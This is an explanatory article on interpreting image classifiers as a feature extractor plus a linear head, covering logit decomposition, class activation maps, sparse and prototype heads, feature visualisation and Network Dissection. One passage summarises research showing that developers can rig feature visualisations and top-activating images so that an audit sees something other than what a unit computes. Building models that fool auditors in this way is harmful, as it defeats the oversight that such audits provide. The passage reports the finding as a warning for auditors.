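# Explaining a deep network as a feature extractor plus a classifier: uses and limits

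## A network as a feature extractor followed by a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "shovel". Since about 2012 the most accurate ones have been deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps. Training on labelled pictures sets the constants in these steps, called weights or parameters. There are millions of weights and no person chose any of them, so reading through them gives almost no idea why the network labelled one photograph "zebra" and another "horse".

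Much of the research on explaining such networks begins by dividing the network in two. A large *feature extractor*, g, turns the image x into a list of numbers, the *feature vector* z = g(x). A small *classifier head*, h, turns that list into a score for every class. The whole network is then

f(x) = h(g(x)).

This split is appealing because h is often a single layer of weighted sums, which a person can follow. Researchers can also study z, a much shorter list of numbers than the image, without first working out how g produced it.

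### One image through ResNet-50

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which papers on explanation still use as a standard subject. The network sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled training photographs.

PyTorch's *resnet50*, the reference page for a widely used software version of the network, describes how to standardise a photograph before the network processes it, by resizing it, cutting out the central 224 × 224 pixels and rescaling the colour values. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

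The first step is a *convolution*, in which a small window of weights, called a filter, slides across the image. At each stop, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers under the window and adds up the products. The sum is large where the part of the image under the window resembles the pattern in the filter, such as an edge between dark and light. The sums from all of a filter's stops form a grid called a *channel*. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels that move two pixels at a time, which gives 64 channels of 112 × 112 numbers. A filter keeps the same weights at every stop, so the layer needs only 64 × 7 × 7 × 3 = 9,408 weights. After each convolution, the network rescales the results and usually applies a *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

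*Pooling* summarises the values at neighbouring positions in a channel with one number. The next layer uses max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 window and shrinks the grids to 56 × 56.

Most of the network is a stack of sixteen *residual blocks*. Each block passes its input u through three convolutions, which together compute F(u), and then adds the input back: y = F(u) + u. The path that carries u around the convolutions is the *skip connection*. He and colleagues added it because very deep networks without it trained badly. Without skip connections, their 34-layer network had a higher error rate on ImageNet than their 18-layer network (28.54% against 27.94%). With skip connections, the deeper network had the lower error rate (25.03% against 27.88%).

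On its way through the blocks the image loses spatial detail and gains channels:

| Step | Size of the output | Count of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 |
| Max pooling | 56 × 56 × 64 | 200,704 |
| 3 residual blocks | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 |
| 4 residual blocks | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 |
| 6 residual blocks | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 |
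| 3 residual blocks | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 |
| Average pooling | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Linear layer | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Average pooling replaces each of the last 7 × 7 grids with its mean, producing a feature vector of 2,048 numbers. Each coordinate of this vector is called a *unit*, a word also used for a whole channel in an earlier layer. A unit's value depends on how strongly its channel responded across the picture, not on where it responded. The value is never negative because a ReLU precedes the averaging.

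The last step is a *linear layer*. For each class k it multiplies every unit by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s_k = w_k1 z_1 + w_k2 z_2 + … + w_k2048 z_2048 + b_k.

The score s_k is the *logit* of class k, and W is the table of all the weights, with one row for each class. *Softmax* turns the logits into probabilities using p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j). For three classes with logits 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the class with the largest logit is the predicted label, and many explanation methods skip softmax and work on the logits.

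This layer has 2,048 weights and one constant for each of 1,000 classes, for a total of 2,049,000 parameters. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* lists 25,557,032 for the whole network. The last layer therefore holds 8.0% of the parameters, and understanding it completely would still leave the other 23.5 million, all in g, unexplained.

### Where a cut is possible

The network can also be split before the last layer. ResNet-50 is a feedforward network, meaning that data moves through it in one direction, so it can be written as a composition of steps, f = f_n ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1. For any k, the first k steps can serve as the feature extractor g and the rest as the classifier h. Together they give exactly the same logits as the undivided network. In the PyTorch code, the forward pass is a list of eleven steps, each of which takes only the previous step's output. A researcher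 can stop after any step, save its output, alter it and run the remaining steps.

Papers use different letters for the two parts. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses g and h. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) uses E for the extractor and C for the classifier, with the chosen layer as a subscript because each layer gives a different pair. Splitting the network at an early layer leaves most of it in the classifier, h.

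If the network is cut inside a residual block, the head h may need two inputs. The code stores the block's input u as "identity", runs three convolutions, and adds the stored copy at the end. After a cut following the first convolution, h needs that convolution's output for the remaining two convolutions and u for the addition. The convolution's output alone does not determine the logits. In the second block of ResNet-50, the first convolution gives 64 channels and u has 256 on the same grid, so a researcher who saved only the convolution's output would have a fifth of what h needs. A cut between blocks avoids this problem because the addition has already merged the two paths.

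Even when a network is split at the last convenient point, the remaining classifier, or head, is simpler in some architectures than in others. In ResNet-50, only average pooling and one linear layer follow the final block. The older VGG networks end in several layers with ReLUs between them, so the effect of one unit depends on the values of others. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small set of units that is enough to preserve the network's prediction. Because of this difference, it switches units off one at a time in a ResNet-50 but has to search through combinations in a VGG network.

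### From hand-made features to reused ones

The two-part design is older than deep learning. For years engineers wrote the feature extractor by hand and trained only the classifier. He and colleagues mention two of the stronger methods, VLAD and Fisher vectors. VLAD compares local patches of an image with a fixed dictionary of typical patches and encodes the differences as one long vector. Engineers then trained a separate classifier to sort these vectors. Deep networks replaced the hand-written extractor with layers that are trained together with the classifier. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, one such network, AlexNet, failed to include the correct label in its five guesses for 16% of images, compared with 26% for the next best entry.

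The learned features were also useful for tasks other than the one that produced them. Kaiming He and colleagues used ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50 trained to label whole photographs, to find objects and draw boxes around them. They split the network before the last group of residual blocks and ran the earlier part once over the full image. They then ran the last group separately on each candidate region and replaced the old classification layer with two new layers, one to name the object and one to adjust its box. When they replaced VGG-16 with this network and kept the rest of the detector the same, the standard score on COCO, a detection benchmark, rose from 21.2 to 27.2, a gain they attribute entirely to the learned representations.

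Putting a new head on an existing extractor is now routine. In one test from *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) took a network pretrained on ImageNet, added a linear head that maps 768 features to seven kinds of skin lesion, and trained it further on about 8,000 medical images. It reached a balanced accuracy (the average over the seven classes) of 0.846.

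Reuse works because g places images with similar content near each other. *Sheaves as a Framework for Understanding and Interpreting Model Fit* (Kvinge, Joslyn and colleagues, 2021) includes this property in its description of a feature extractor: if the distance between g(x₁) and g(x₂) is small, the two images are likely to have similar content. The arithmetic does not guarantee this similarity.

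Researchers also train new heads to study the features themselves. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on frozen feature vectors to predict a chosen property of the input, such as whether the animal in a picture has stripes. Its accuracy on new inputs measures how well a linear classifier can recover that property from the features.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool and reported that the classes become steadily easier to separate linearly from one layer to the next. It explains this as an indirect effect of the final layer. Because that layer is linear, training favours features that a linear layer can separate, and the earlier layers move towards that arrangement in stages. Probes are now used well beyond images. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security flaws in code, describes the usual practice with language models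 as placing one probe after each layer and training it on something simple, such as the number of lines in a program.

### The same cut in vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which have no stack of convolutions. A typical one divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a *token*. It then passes the tokens through a series of blocks, where self-attention lets every token take in information from all the others. Khadka and colleagues treat both vision transformers and convolutional networks as a feature extractor followed by a classifier head.

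*An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes two ways to get the feature vector. One pools the final patch tokens into one vector, and the other adds an extra learned token at the start and uses its final value. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), the paper behind the standard design, used the extra token, known as the *class token*, and fed its final value to a small classifier with one hidden layer. Average pooling with a linear classifier did very poorly at first because of the learning rate, the size of the steps in training, but the two designs worked about equally well with a suitable rate.

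A class token raises the same problem as a skip connection, because a cut before the last block has to carry it along with the patch tokens. Khadka and colleagues switch off patch tokens at the input to the final block but always keep the class token. When Akash and colleagues removed named concepts from only the patch tokens late in a vision transformer, the prediction hardly changed. Their deletion score, which is high when removing concepts damages the prediction, was 0.02, compared with 0.902 for the same method on a convolutional network. They warn against comparing the two scores directly, because the transformer's head takes its input from the class token, which still held information from the intact image. They also found that the concepts spread over the background or the outline of the object, so the untouched class token only partly explains the low score.

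### The argument behind the split

Fel and colleagues give a good example of an explanation that the split makes possible. A ResNet-50 had labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". Their method expressed the network's features in terms of a small set of concepts and ranked "dirt" and "ski pants" as the most influential. Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people often wear ski pants while clearing snow from a driveway. Anyone who accepts this or a similar explanation relies on an argument with four premises.

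1. The head is simple enough to follow. With average pooling and one linear layer after the cut, Zhang and colleagues point out, h is a plain linear model whose weights stay the same for every image.
2. The feature vector divides into parts that a person can name. A part may be one unit or a *direction*, a weighted combination of units treated as a single quantity, and the property that a person matches to it is a *concept*. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in the space between extractor and head.
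3. The names hold on the inputs that matter. Whatever earned the name "ski pants" on ordinary photographs has to be the same thing that responds to an astronaut's suit.
4. What a researcher finds in the features is what the head uses. Fel and colleagues raise this worry themselves: a concept that makes sense to people need not be one that the model uses to classify, and finding information in z is different from showing that it affects the output.

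Therefore the named parts, together with the way h combines them, explain the decision.

When ResNet-50 is split just before its linear layer, the head is simple by design, which anyone can check in the code. The three claims about names and use are empirical and concern one set of trained weights and particular images. PyTorch distributes two sets of weights for ResNet-50, with the same layers and number of parameters, which label 76.1% and 80.9% of ImageNet test images correctly. A name that fits unit 512 in one set may not fit unit 512 in the other. An explanation is *faithful* when it identifies what the network uses. The astronaut story could be unfaithful even if every logit were computed correctly, if the direction called "ski pants" responded to any bulky white fabric.

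## What a linear classifier shows about a decision

The arithmetic supports the first premise, that a person can follow ResNet-50's linear head. But following the head takes more care than reading off the largest terms.

### Splitting a logit into terms

Because the logit of class k is a weighted sum, it splits exactly into one term per unit, w_ki z_i, plus the constant b_k.

Suppose a small head has three units, two classes and no constants, and an image produces the feature vector z = (3, 1, 2). The weights are (0.8, −0.2, 0.5) for dog and (0.1, 0.9, 0.5) for cat.

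| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2.4 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Cat | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Dog minus cat | 2.1 | −1.1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The predicted label is "dog". Unit 1 puts dog ahead of cat by 2.1, and unit 2 reduces that lead by 1.1. Unit 3 adds 1.0 to both scores, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, even though it looks like the second most important reason in the dog row.

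Softmax depends on differences in the same way, however many classes there are. Two probabilities from one image share a denominator, which cancels in their ratio:

p_dog / p_cat = exp(s_dog) / exp(s_cat) = exp(s_dog − s_cat).

A lead of 1.0 makes dog 2.72 times as probable as cat, which is 0.73 against 0.27. Adding the same number to every logit changes no difference and therefore no probability. The quantity to explain is the lead of class k over some other class m:

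s_k − s_m = Σ_i (w_ki − w_mi) z_i + (b_k − b_m).

The answer depends on which class dog is compared with. If the head also had a class "truck" with a weight of −0.5 on unit 3, that unit would add 2.0 to dog's lead over truck but still nothing to its lead over cat. For the same reason, a single weight means little by itself. Without the truck class, subtracting 0.5 from the third weight of both dog and cat lowers the logits to 2.2 and 1.2 but doesn't change the probabilities.

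The terms also depend on a choice of baseline, since they measure each unit from zero. In ResNet-50, a value of zero means that the channel's output was zero everywhere in the image. If unit 1 had the value 3 on every image, it would always add 2.1 to dog's lead, although it did nothing to distinguish one image from another. A researcher can instead measure each unit from its average value, using w_ki (z_i − mean of z_i) and moving the remainder into the constant. Both breakdowns add up exactly, but they can rank the units differently.

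### Changes that cannot affect the output

Some changes to the feature vector have no effect on the predicted probabilities. In ResNet-50, these probabilities depend only on the differences between the 1,000 rows of W. A change v therefore leaves them all the same if D v = 0, where D is the 999-row matrix formed by subtracting the last row of W from each of the others. This gives 999 linear equations in 2,048 unknowns, so the solutions form a space of at least 2,048 − 999 = 1,049 dimensions. The *null space* of W, which contains the changes that leave even the logits the same, has at least 1,048 dimensions. The bound for probabilities is one higher because raising all the logits equally doesn't change the probabilities.

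Changes to units that affect the choice can cancel, so this does not mean that 1,049 units are unused. In the dog and cat example, only units 1 and 2 affect the choice. Adding (1.1, 0.7, 0) to the feature vector changes both units and gives (4.1, 1.7, 2). The logits rise to 3.94 and 2.94, but the lead is still 1.0 because the effects of the two changes on it cancel.

Any feature vector is the sum of a part that lies in the cancelled directions and a part perpendicular to them, and the second part alone fixes the probabilities. For a linear layer with weights A and independent rows, Gupta, Ajanthan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning*, write the two parts as

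z_r = Aᵀ(A Aᵀ)⁻¹ A z and z_n = z − z_r,

where z_n is the part that A maps to zero. Putting D in place of A gives the split for probabilities.

The weights of the head define z_n, and a property of the picture need not fall wholly inside or outside it. For example, replacing the grass behind a dog with sand changes the pixels, and g turns that change into a movement of z. Part of the movement may lie in the cancelled directions while the rest changes the label. The algebra therefore doesn't show that the network extracts the background and then ignores it.

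Gupta and colleagues found class information both in the part of the features that a linear layer uses and in the part it cancels. They studied extractors trained without class labels, where a small extra layer, the projection head, sits on top of the extractor during training and is discarded afterwards. They took the part of the features that a linear projection head cancels and trained a new linear classifier on that part alone. On three smaller image collections, the cancelled part gave better class predictions than the projection head's output. On ImageNet it did worse than the output but still much better than guessing. The result shows that a cancelled component can be rich in information that matters to a researcher, but it doesn't show how much class information ResNet-50's last layer cancels, because their projection head never scored classes.

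Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe an "orthogonal blind spot" of linear heads, which is easy to confuse with the null space. Their main network, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, has 768 units and 1,000 classes, so the counting argument above doesn't guarantee any cancelled directions. The blind spot concerns the confidence score, which is the largest softmax probability. Many systems accept a prediction automatically when this score is high. At any given feature vector, the score rises fastest in one direction, and a very small step in any of the 767 perpendicular directions barely changes it. The direction of fastest increase differs from image to image, and a large perpendicular step can change the score a great deal.

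Their detector, CANARY, uses this gap to catch confident mistakes. It first finds the 512 directions along which the feature vectors of correctly classified training images vary most. It removes those directions from a new image's feature vector, which leaves 256 dimensions in ViT-B/16. It then measures how far the remainder is from the remainders of training images in the predicted class. A large distance suggests that the prediction is wrong, and CANARY combines this distance with the confidence score.

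Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images each. On their main measure of how well a score ranks correct predictions above errors, CANARY matched or beat plain confidence in 382 of 385 cases. The gains were small. The chance that a correct prediction outranks a wrong one rose from 0.832 to 0.841 in the network where confidence worked worst, and from 0.8537 to 0.8545 in ViT-B/16. CANARY also misses errors where the image's features are typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim choose the 256 dimensions by how little the features vary there, not by the head's weights, so the remainder may still affect the logits. They show that z contains evidence of mistakes that is missing from the confidence score, but not what led the network to make those mistakes.

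### Class activation maps

The terms so far belong to units, which have no position in the image. When average pooling comes just before the linear layer, a researcher can rearrange the same sum by position. Let a_i(p) be the value of channel i in cell p of the final 7 × 7 grid. Each unit is the mean of its channel, z_i = (1/49) Σ_p a_i(p), so

s_k = Σ_i w_ki (1/49) Σ_p a_i(p) + b_k = (1/49) Σ_p M_k(p) + b_k,

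where M_k(p) = Σ_i w_ki a_i(p).

The grid M_k is the *class activation map* of class k. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced it and showed it as a heat map, enlarged to the size of the photograph and laid over it. The map involves no approximation, because averaging and taking a weighted sum give the same result in either order.

Suppose that the feature vector (3, 1, 2) was the average of a grid with just two cells.

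| | Left cell | Right cell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel values | (5, 0, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (3, 1, 2) |
| Dog map | 5.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Cat map | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Dog minus cat | 3.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |

The dog map is positive in the right cell, even though that cell favours cat over dog by 1.5. Like a list of terms for one class, a heat map for one class doesn't show whether the evidence favours that class over its rival. Subtracting the rival class's map fixes this.

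Zhou and colleagues tested their maps on a benchmark that involves naming an object and drawing a box around it. They kept the part of each map above 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. A network trained only on labels had an error rate of 37.1%, against 34.2% for an AlexNet trained with boxes. The maps clearly worked for locating objects. Zhou and colleagues also claimed that the method can highlight exactly which regions matter for telling classes apart. The benchmark does not test this stronger claim, because a map can score well by covering the object whether or not the network relied on the object.

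The stronger claim runs into trouble at the step where the small grid becomes a large heat map. Each of the 49 cells corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, and enlarging the grid places the cell's heat on that patch. But the cell's value depends on a much larger area, its *receptive field*. Every convolution wider than one pixel takes in neighbouring values, which earlier layers computed from neighbours of their own, and the area grows with each layer. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width as

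r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) × (product of the strides of all layers before l),

where k_l is the width of the window in layer l and its stride is the number of positions it moves at each step. For a TensorFlow version of ResNet-50 they obtain 483 pixels. The image is only 224 pixels wide, so even a corner cell can depend on every pixel.

Pixels near the centre of a receptive field have more influence on the cell than those near the edge, because they reach it by more routes through the network. According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), influence falls off roughly along a bell curve and is concentrated in a fraction of the full field. This helps explain why the maps find objects as well as they do.

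Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, checked individual cells. They altered an image in small steps until the chosen cell's activations approached zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. When a ResNet-101 was given an image of a bear, some cells depended on a compact part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on most of the body and the surroundings. In deep face recognition networks, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face, whereas in a shallower network they depended on pixels closer to the matching positions in the image. A high value at the top of a heat map could therefore come from pixels well below it. The network's layout can also affect the map. A textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), mentions DeepLab, whose widely spaced filters produce a checkerboard map even for an object in one place.

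The popular extension Grad-CAM can be applied to heads with more than average pooling and a linear layer. It replaces each weight w_ki with the average *gradient* of the logit over channel i, meaning how fast the logit changes as the channel's values change. With only average pooling and a linear layer, the gradient is the same in every cell, and Grad-CAM reproduces the original map up to scale, except that it sets negative values to zero. Other heads may use the top of a channel and ignore the bottom, but Grad-CAM still gives the whole channel one coefficient.

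In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-style network so that they knew which pixels it could not use. In the first layer after the convolutions, they fixed the weights for the lower part of the grid at zero, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not influence the output. The network still had the correct label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of images. Grad-CAM highlighted areas in the unused rows anyway. Most of the related methods they examined also use a single coefficient per channel. The exception is HiResCAM, which weights each cell separately.

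### Heads with fewer weights

A breakdown into 2,048 terms is exact but too long to read. Looking only at the ten largest weights is quicker but leaves much out, as Wong, Santurkar and Mądry showed in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021). Their ResNet-50 labelled 74.03% of ImageNet images correctly. Accuracy fell to 58.46% with only the ten largest weights per class, and to 55.22% with those ten removed and all the others kept. Much of what the head does is therefore spread over small weights. *CI-CBM* (2026), a paper on classifiers that learn new classes over time, gives an example of the same pattern in single predictions. Without a penalty on the number of weights, each top-ranked term added little and the combined remainder dominated the score.

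Wong and colleagues replaced the head with a *sparse* one, in which most weights are exactly zero. They froze the extractor, rescaled every unit to the same average and spread, and fitted a new linear layer by minimising

classification error + λ [ (1 − α)/2 · Σ w² + α · Σ |w| ].

This is the elastic net, a standard method from statistics. The |w| term adds the same penalty per unit of weight, however small the weight already is, so weights that improve the fit too little become exactly zero. The w² term mostly shrinks large weights. A very high λ sets every weight in the head to zero, and lowering it step by step produces a series of increasingly dense heads. From this series they chose the sparsest head whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. Existing software could not handle ImageNet's size, so they wrote a solver that computes the whole series in hours on one GPU.

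The sparse head used about 20 to 30 units per class and labelled 72.24% of images correctly, 1.79 percentage points less than the dense head. Its largest weights were also a much better summary of it than the dense head's were. Accuracy was 69.78% with only the ten largest weights per class and 10.84% with only the rest.

To test whether sparse heads are easier to understand, Wong and colleagues showed online workers five randomly chosen units that a head used for a class, with each unit's weight and images that activated it. Without being told the name of the class, the workers guessed which of three photographs the model would score highest for it. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse head and 35.6% for the dense one, where chance is 33.3%. Some of the gap follows from the design, because five units make up a much larger share of the sum in a sparse head than in a dense one.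 But this is also the practical reason to use sparse heads, since nobody inspects all 2,048 units of a dense one.

A sparse head is a new classifier, and its terms explain its own decisions. It shares an extractor with the original network and comes close to it in accuracy, but on a particular photograph the original may have reached its answer through weights that the sparse head lacks. Someone who wants to deploy a readable model can simply use the sparse version. Someone auditing a model already in use has to check that the two agree. (Refitting the head on frozen features has a separate use against misleading cues, when the new training data are balanced.)

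Later work produced even sparser heads. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet with 0.24% of the weights remaining, which would be about five weights per class for 2,048 units. Its heads generally beat Wong and colleagues' at equal sparsity.

In *Take 5* (2023), Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn in Hanover also cut the total number of units. They use 5 units per class out of only 50, and keep 97% to 100% of the original accuracy on four benchmarks. Because there are fewer units than classes, each unit has to serve several classes, which discourages units that detect only one. *Q-SENN* (2023), which simplifies the weights further, describes the procedure. The researchers first train the network with a penalty on units that respond to the same place. They then select 50 units, use Wong and colleagues'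 solver to find a sparse head, and train the extractor again with that head fixed.

The next version, *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), allows only the weights 0 and 1. It chooses the units and assigns them to classes in a single optimisation, which favours units whose activity correlates with their classes, penalises the selection of similar units, and forbids two classes from having the same set. Each class has a set of units, typically five, and its logit is the sum of their activities. Classes are easy to compare because shared units cancel. In one example, the sets for Rottweiler and Doberman differ only in units that respond to the dog's head. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the design to a general-purpose vision model and adds a learned step that converts the model's features into ones suited to a yes-or-no assignment.

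### Rows of weights as prototypes

We can also read a class's row of weights in the head as a template. The logit is the dot product of that row with z, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. On this reading, the row for "sparrow" would be the feature vector of an ideal sparrow, or a *prototype*.

In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) show that in any network with average pooling and a linear head, each row of the head's weights can formally be read as representing its class, but that this reading describes the data badly. They measured the cosine between each row and the feature vectors of its own class, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a ResNet-34, the average was 0.48 for handwritten digits, 0.46 for ten kinds of everyday object and 0.51 for 200 bird species, all close to the cosine of a 60-degree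 angle. In a two-dimensional plot of twenty sparrow species, the rows were scattered and rarely near the birds they were supposed to represent.

The class probabilities depend only on the differences between the rows of the weight matrix, so adding the same vector to every row can change the rows' directions without changing any probability. Training requires the rows to separate the classes, but it doesn't require any row to resemble a typical member of its class.

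As a remedy, they compute prototypes from the data. For each class, k-means clustering sorts the training feature vectors into, say, five groups, and the mean of each group becomes a prototype. A new image gets the class of the nearest prototype. With one prototype per class, the average cosine similarity between the prototype and the class's own images was between 0.79 and 0.93. With five per class, accuracy on new images was 78.6% for birds (79.1% with the linear head), 85.6% for objects (86.1%) and 99.4% for digits (99.4%).

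Looking at the training photographs closest to a prototype is easier than looking at a row of numbers. The prototype supports explanations such as "this bird is labelled a sparrow because it resembles these sparrows", but we can no longer tell from the explanation how much each unit contributed. Boubekki and Clemmensen also replaced the classifier, as with sparse heads, so the new classifier may label some images differently from the original even if both are equally accurate.

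### A readable sum of unexplained terms

All of these methods make h easier to follow, but they either leave g unchanged or retrain it to suit h. Knowing that unit 1 put dog ahead by 2.1 explains little to someone who does not know what unit 1 responds to, and working that out is arguably the harder part of the explanation.

Experiments with untrained heads strengthen this objection. In *Regular Polytope Networks*, Pernici, Bruni and colleagues (2021) fixed the weights of the head before training, at the corners of a regular geometric shape, and trained only the extractor. The networks classified images as well as ordinary ones, because the extractor learned to produce feature vectors that lined up with the fixed weights. Since the weights in h don't depend on the training pictures, they contain no information about dogs or cats, and examining them can't show what distinguishes the classes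 in a photograph.

Even a very short sum isn't guaranteed to have terms that make sense. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained the 0-and-1 design on a mixture of bird and car photographs. Each class used at most five units, yet individual units responded both to certain birds and to certain cars. They found signs of the same mixing on ordinary image collections, including ImageNet. Giving such a unit one name would be wrong even if its role in the sum is clear, and deciding what should count as one feature is a separate problem.

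The sum makes explaining the features a smaller task, and one that is easier to check, because it narrows 2,048 units to the few that decided a case and shows how much the decision depends on each. Sometimes a partial understanding of those few is enough to expose a fault. Wong and colleagues applied their sparse heads to a language model that developers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of an abusive comment. The units that counted against abuse responded strongly to those same words. This suggested that adding such a word could make an abusive comment pass as harmless, which the researchers could test without explaining the rest of the network. Adding the single word "christianity" to some abusive comments made the model classify them as harmless.

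MonoQPM can also split the mixed units. It takes all the images that activate a unit, clusters them by which ReLUs inside the network were on or off, and gives each class only the clusters that fit it. On the mixture of birds and cars, this separated the two completely, without any information about which collection each photograph came from. On ImageNet, the model listed enough candidate labels to include the right one 88% of the time, and after the split the lists were on average 66% as long. The researchers could measure this improvement because the head is a plain sum, so each new part has a known effect on the logits.

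## What counts as one feature

An exact sum can still have terms that can't be sensibly named, as Norrenbrock and colleagues' bird-and-car units show. Whether a person can name the parts of a feature vector depends on what counts as a part. Researchers have considered single units, directions and regions as possible parts.

### Units, directions and regions

A direction with weights v has the strength v · z = v_1 z_1 + v_2 z_2 + … in an image. A single unit, the simplest candidate for a feature, is a direction with one weight equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. A search over directions can therefore find everything that a search over units can, but there are infinitely many directions to try.

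A *region* is a set of feature vectors, such as all those close to some point. Regions can capture properties that no direction can. Suppose images with a certain property give the feature vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) equally often, while other images give (0, 0) and (3, 3) equally often. Both groups average (1.5, 1.5), so every weighted sum of the two units has the same average in both, and no cut-off on such a sum can separate them. A region made of two small discs, around (3, 0) and (0, 3), contains the first group and excludes the second. Boubekki and Clemmensen's prototypes are also regions, since each covers the feature vectors nearest to it.

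*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives another reason to consider regions. If features are directions, doubling the length of a feature vector should only increase the amount of each feature it contains. But when more ReLUs follow the cut, doubling the vector can switch some later units on and others off, so the rest of the network may treat it differently. This objection doesn't apply to the last cut in ResNet-50, because no ReLU follows it and doubling z doubles every term in every logit.

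### Naming a unit from pictures

The most direct way to name a unit is to look at the images that activate it most. A researcher runs a collection of images through g and keeps those with the largest z_i. If the top fifteen all show table lamps, the researcher names the unit "table lamp". The same procedure works for a direction, with v · z in place of z_i.

*Feature visualisation* creates an image instead of choosing one. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the way that raises the unit's value fastest:

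x ← x + η ∂z_i/∂x,

where η sets the size of each step. Most versions add terms that favour natural-looking images.

Both methods show what happens near the top of a unit's range. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues proved that this guarantees very little about the rest of the range. For example, suppose one unit computes 0.9p + 0.1q and another computes 0.1p + 0.9q, where p and q lie between 0 and 1. Both units have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so perfect visualisations of the two would be identical. But at (1, 0), the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Someone with only the visualisations couldn't tell whether a unit's value there was closer to its maximum or its minimum.

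Their theorems cover neural networks in general. For any rule that predicts a unit's values from its highest and lowest points, some function has the same two points but makes the rule wrong by at least half the range. This result concerns guarantees, so visualisations of ordinary units could still be informative in practice.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a unit's visualisation matches what the unit responds to in photographs. They used an unmodified ImageNet classifier, Inception-V1, and chose units in its last layer because each stands for a known class. A good visualisation of the "cat" unit should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. But in the first two thirds of the network, the activations for photographs of a class were about as different from those for the class's visualisation as from those for photographs of other classes. The similarity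 rose only in the last third. A name that fits a unit's visualisation may therefore not fit what the unit responds to in photographs.

Someone who controls the network can also make visualisations show anything. Geirhos and colleagues started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during visualisation, and it was right 99.49% of the time. In effect, their deceptive unit computes

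U = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a large number. For a photograph, the left term is zero and U equals F. During visualisation the right term is zero and U equals D. The unit responds to feathers in every photograph that E recognises as one, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. When they did this to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

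They also made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualisation, without changing the network's accuracy. This method doesn't need a classifier. It adds a term to each unit. The term is zero on natural images and becomes active only at the much higher values reached during visualisation.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at real images as well. Real images help less when an auditor doesn't trust the developer. Geirhos and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Nanfack and colleagues, which found that a developer can manipulate the top-activating natural images too.

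### Measuring the overlap with labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced a person's judgement of a few images with a score computed over a whole collection. The method has five steps.

1. Collect images in which people have labelled the areas that show each concept. The collection that Bau and colleagues put together, Broden, has 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes.
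2. Run the images through the network and find the threshold that unit i exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge the unit's grid to the size of each image x and mark the area M_i(x) where the value is above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked area with the area L_c(x) labelled as concept c. The score is *intersection over union*, with both sums running over the images:

   IoU = Σ |M_i(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_i(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

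5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, as long as that score is above 0.04.
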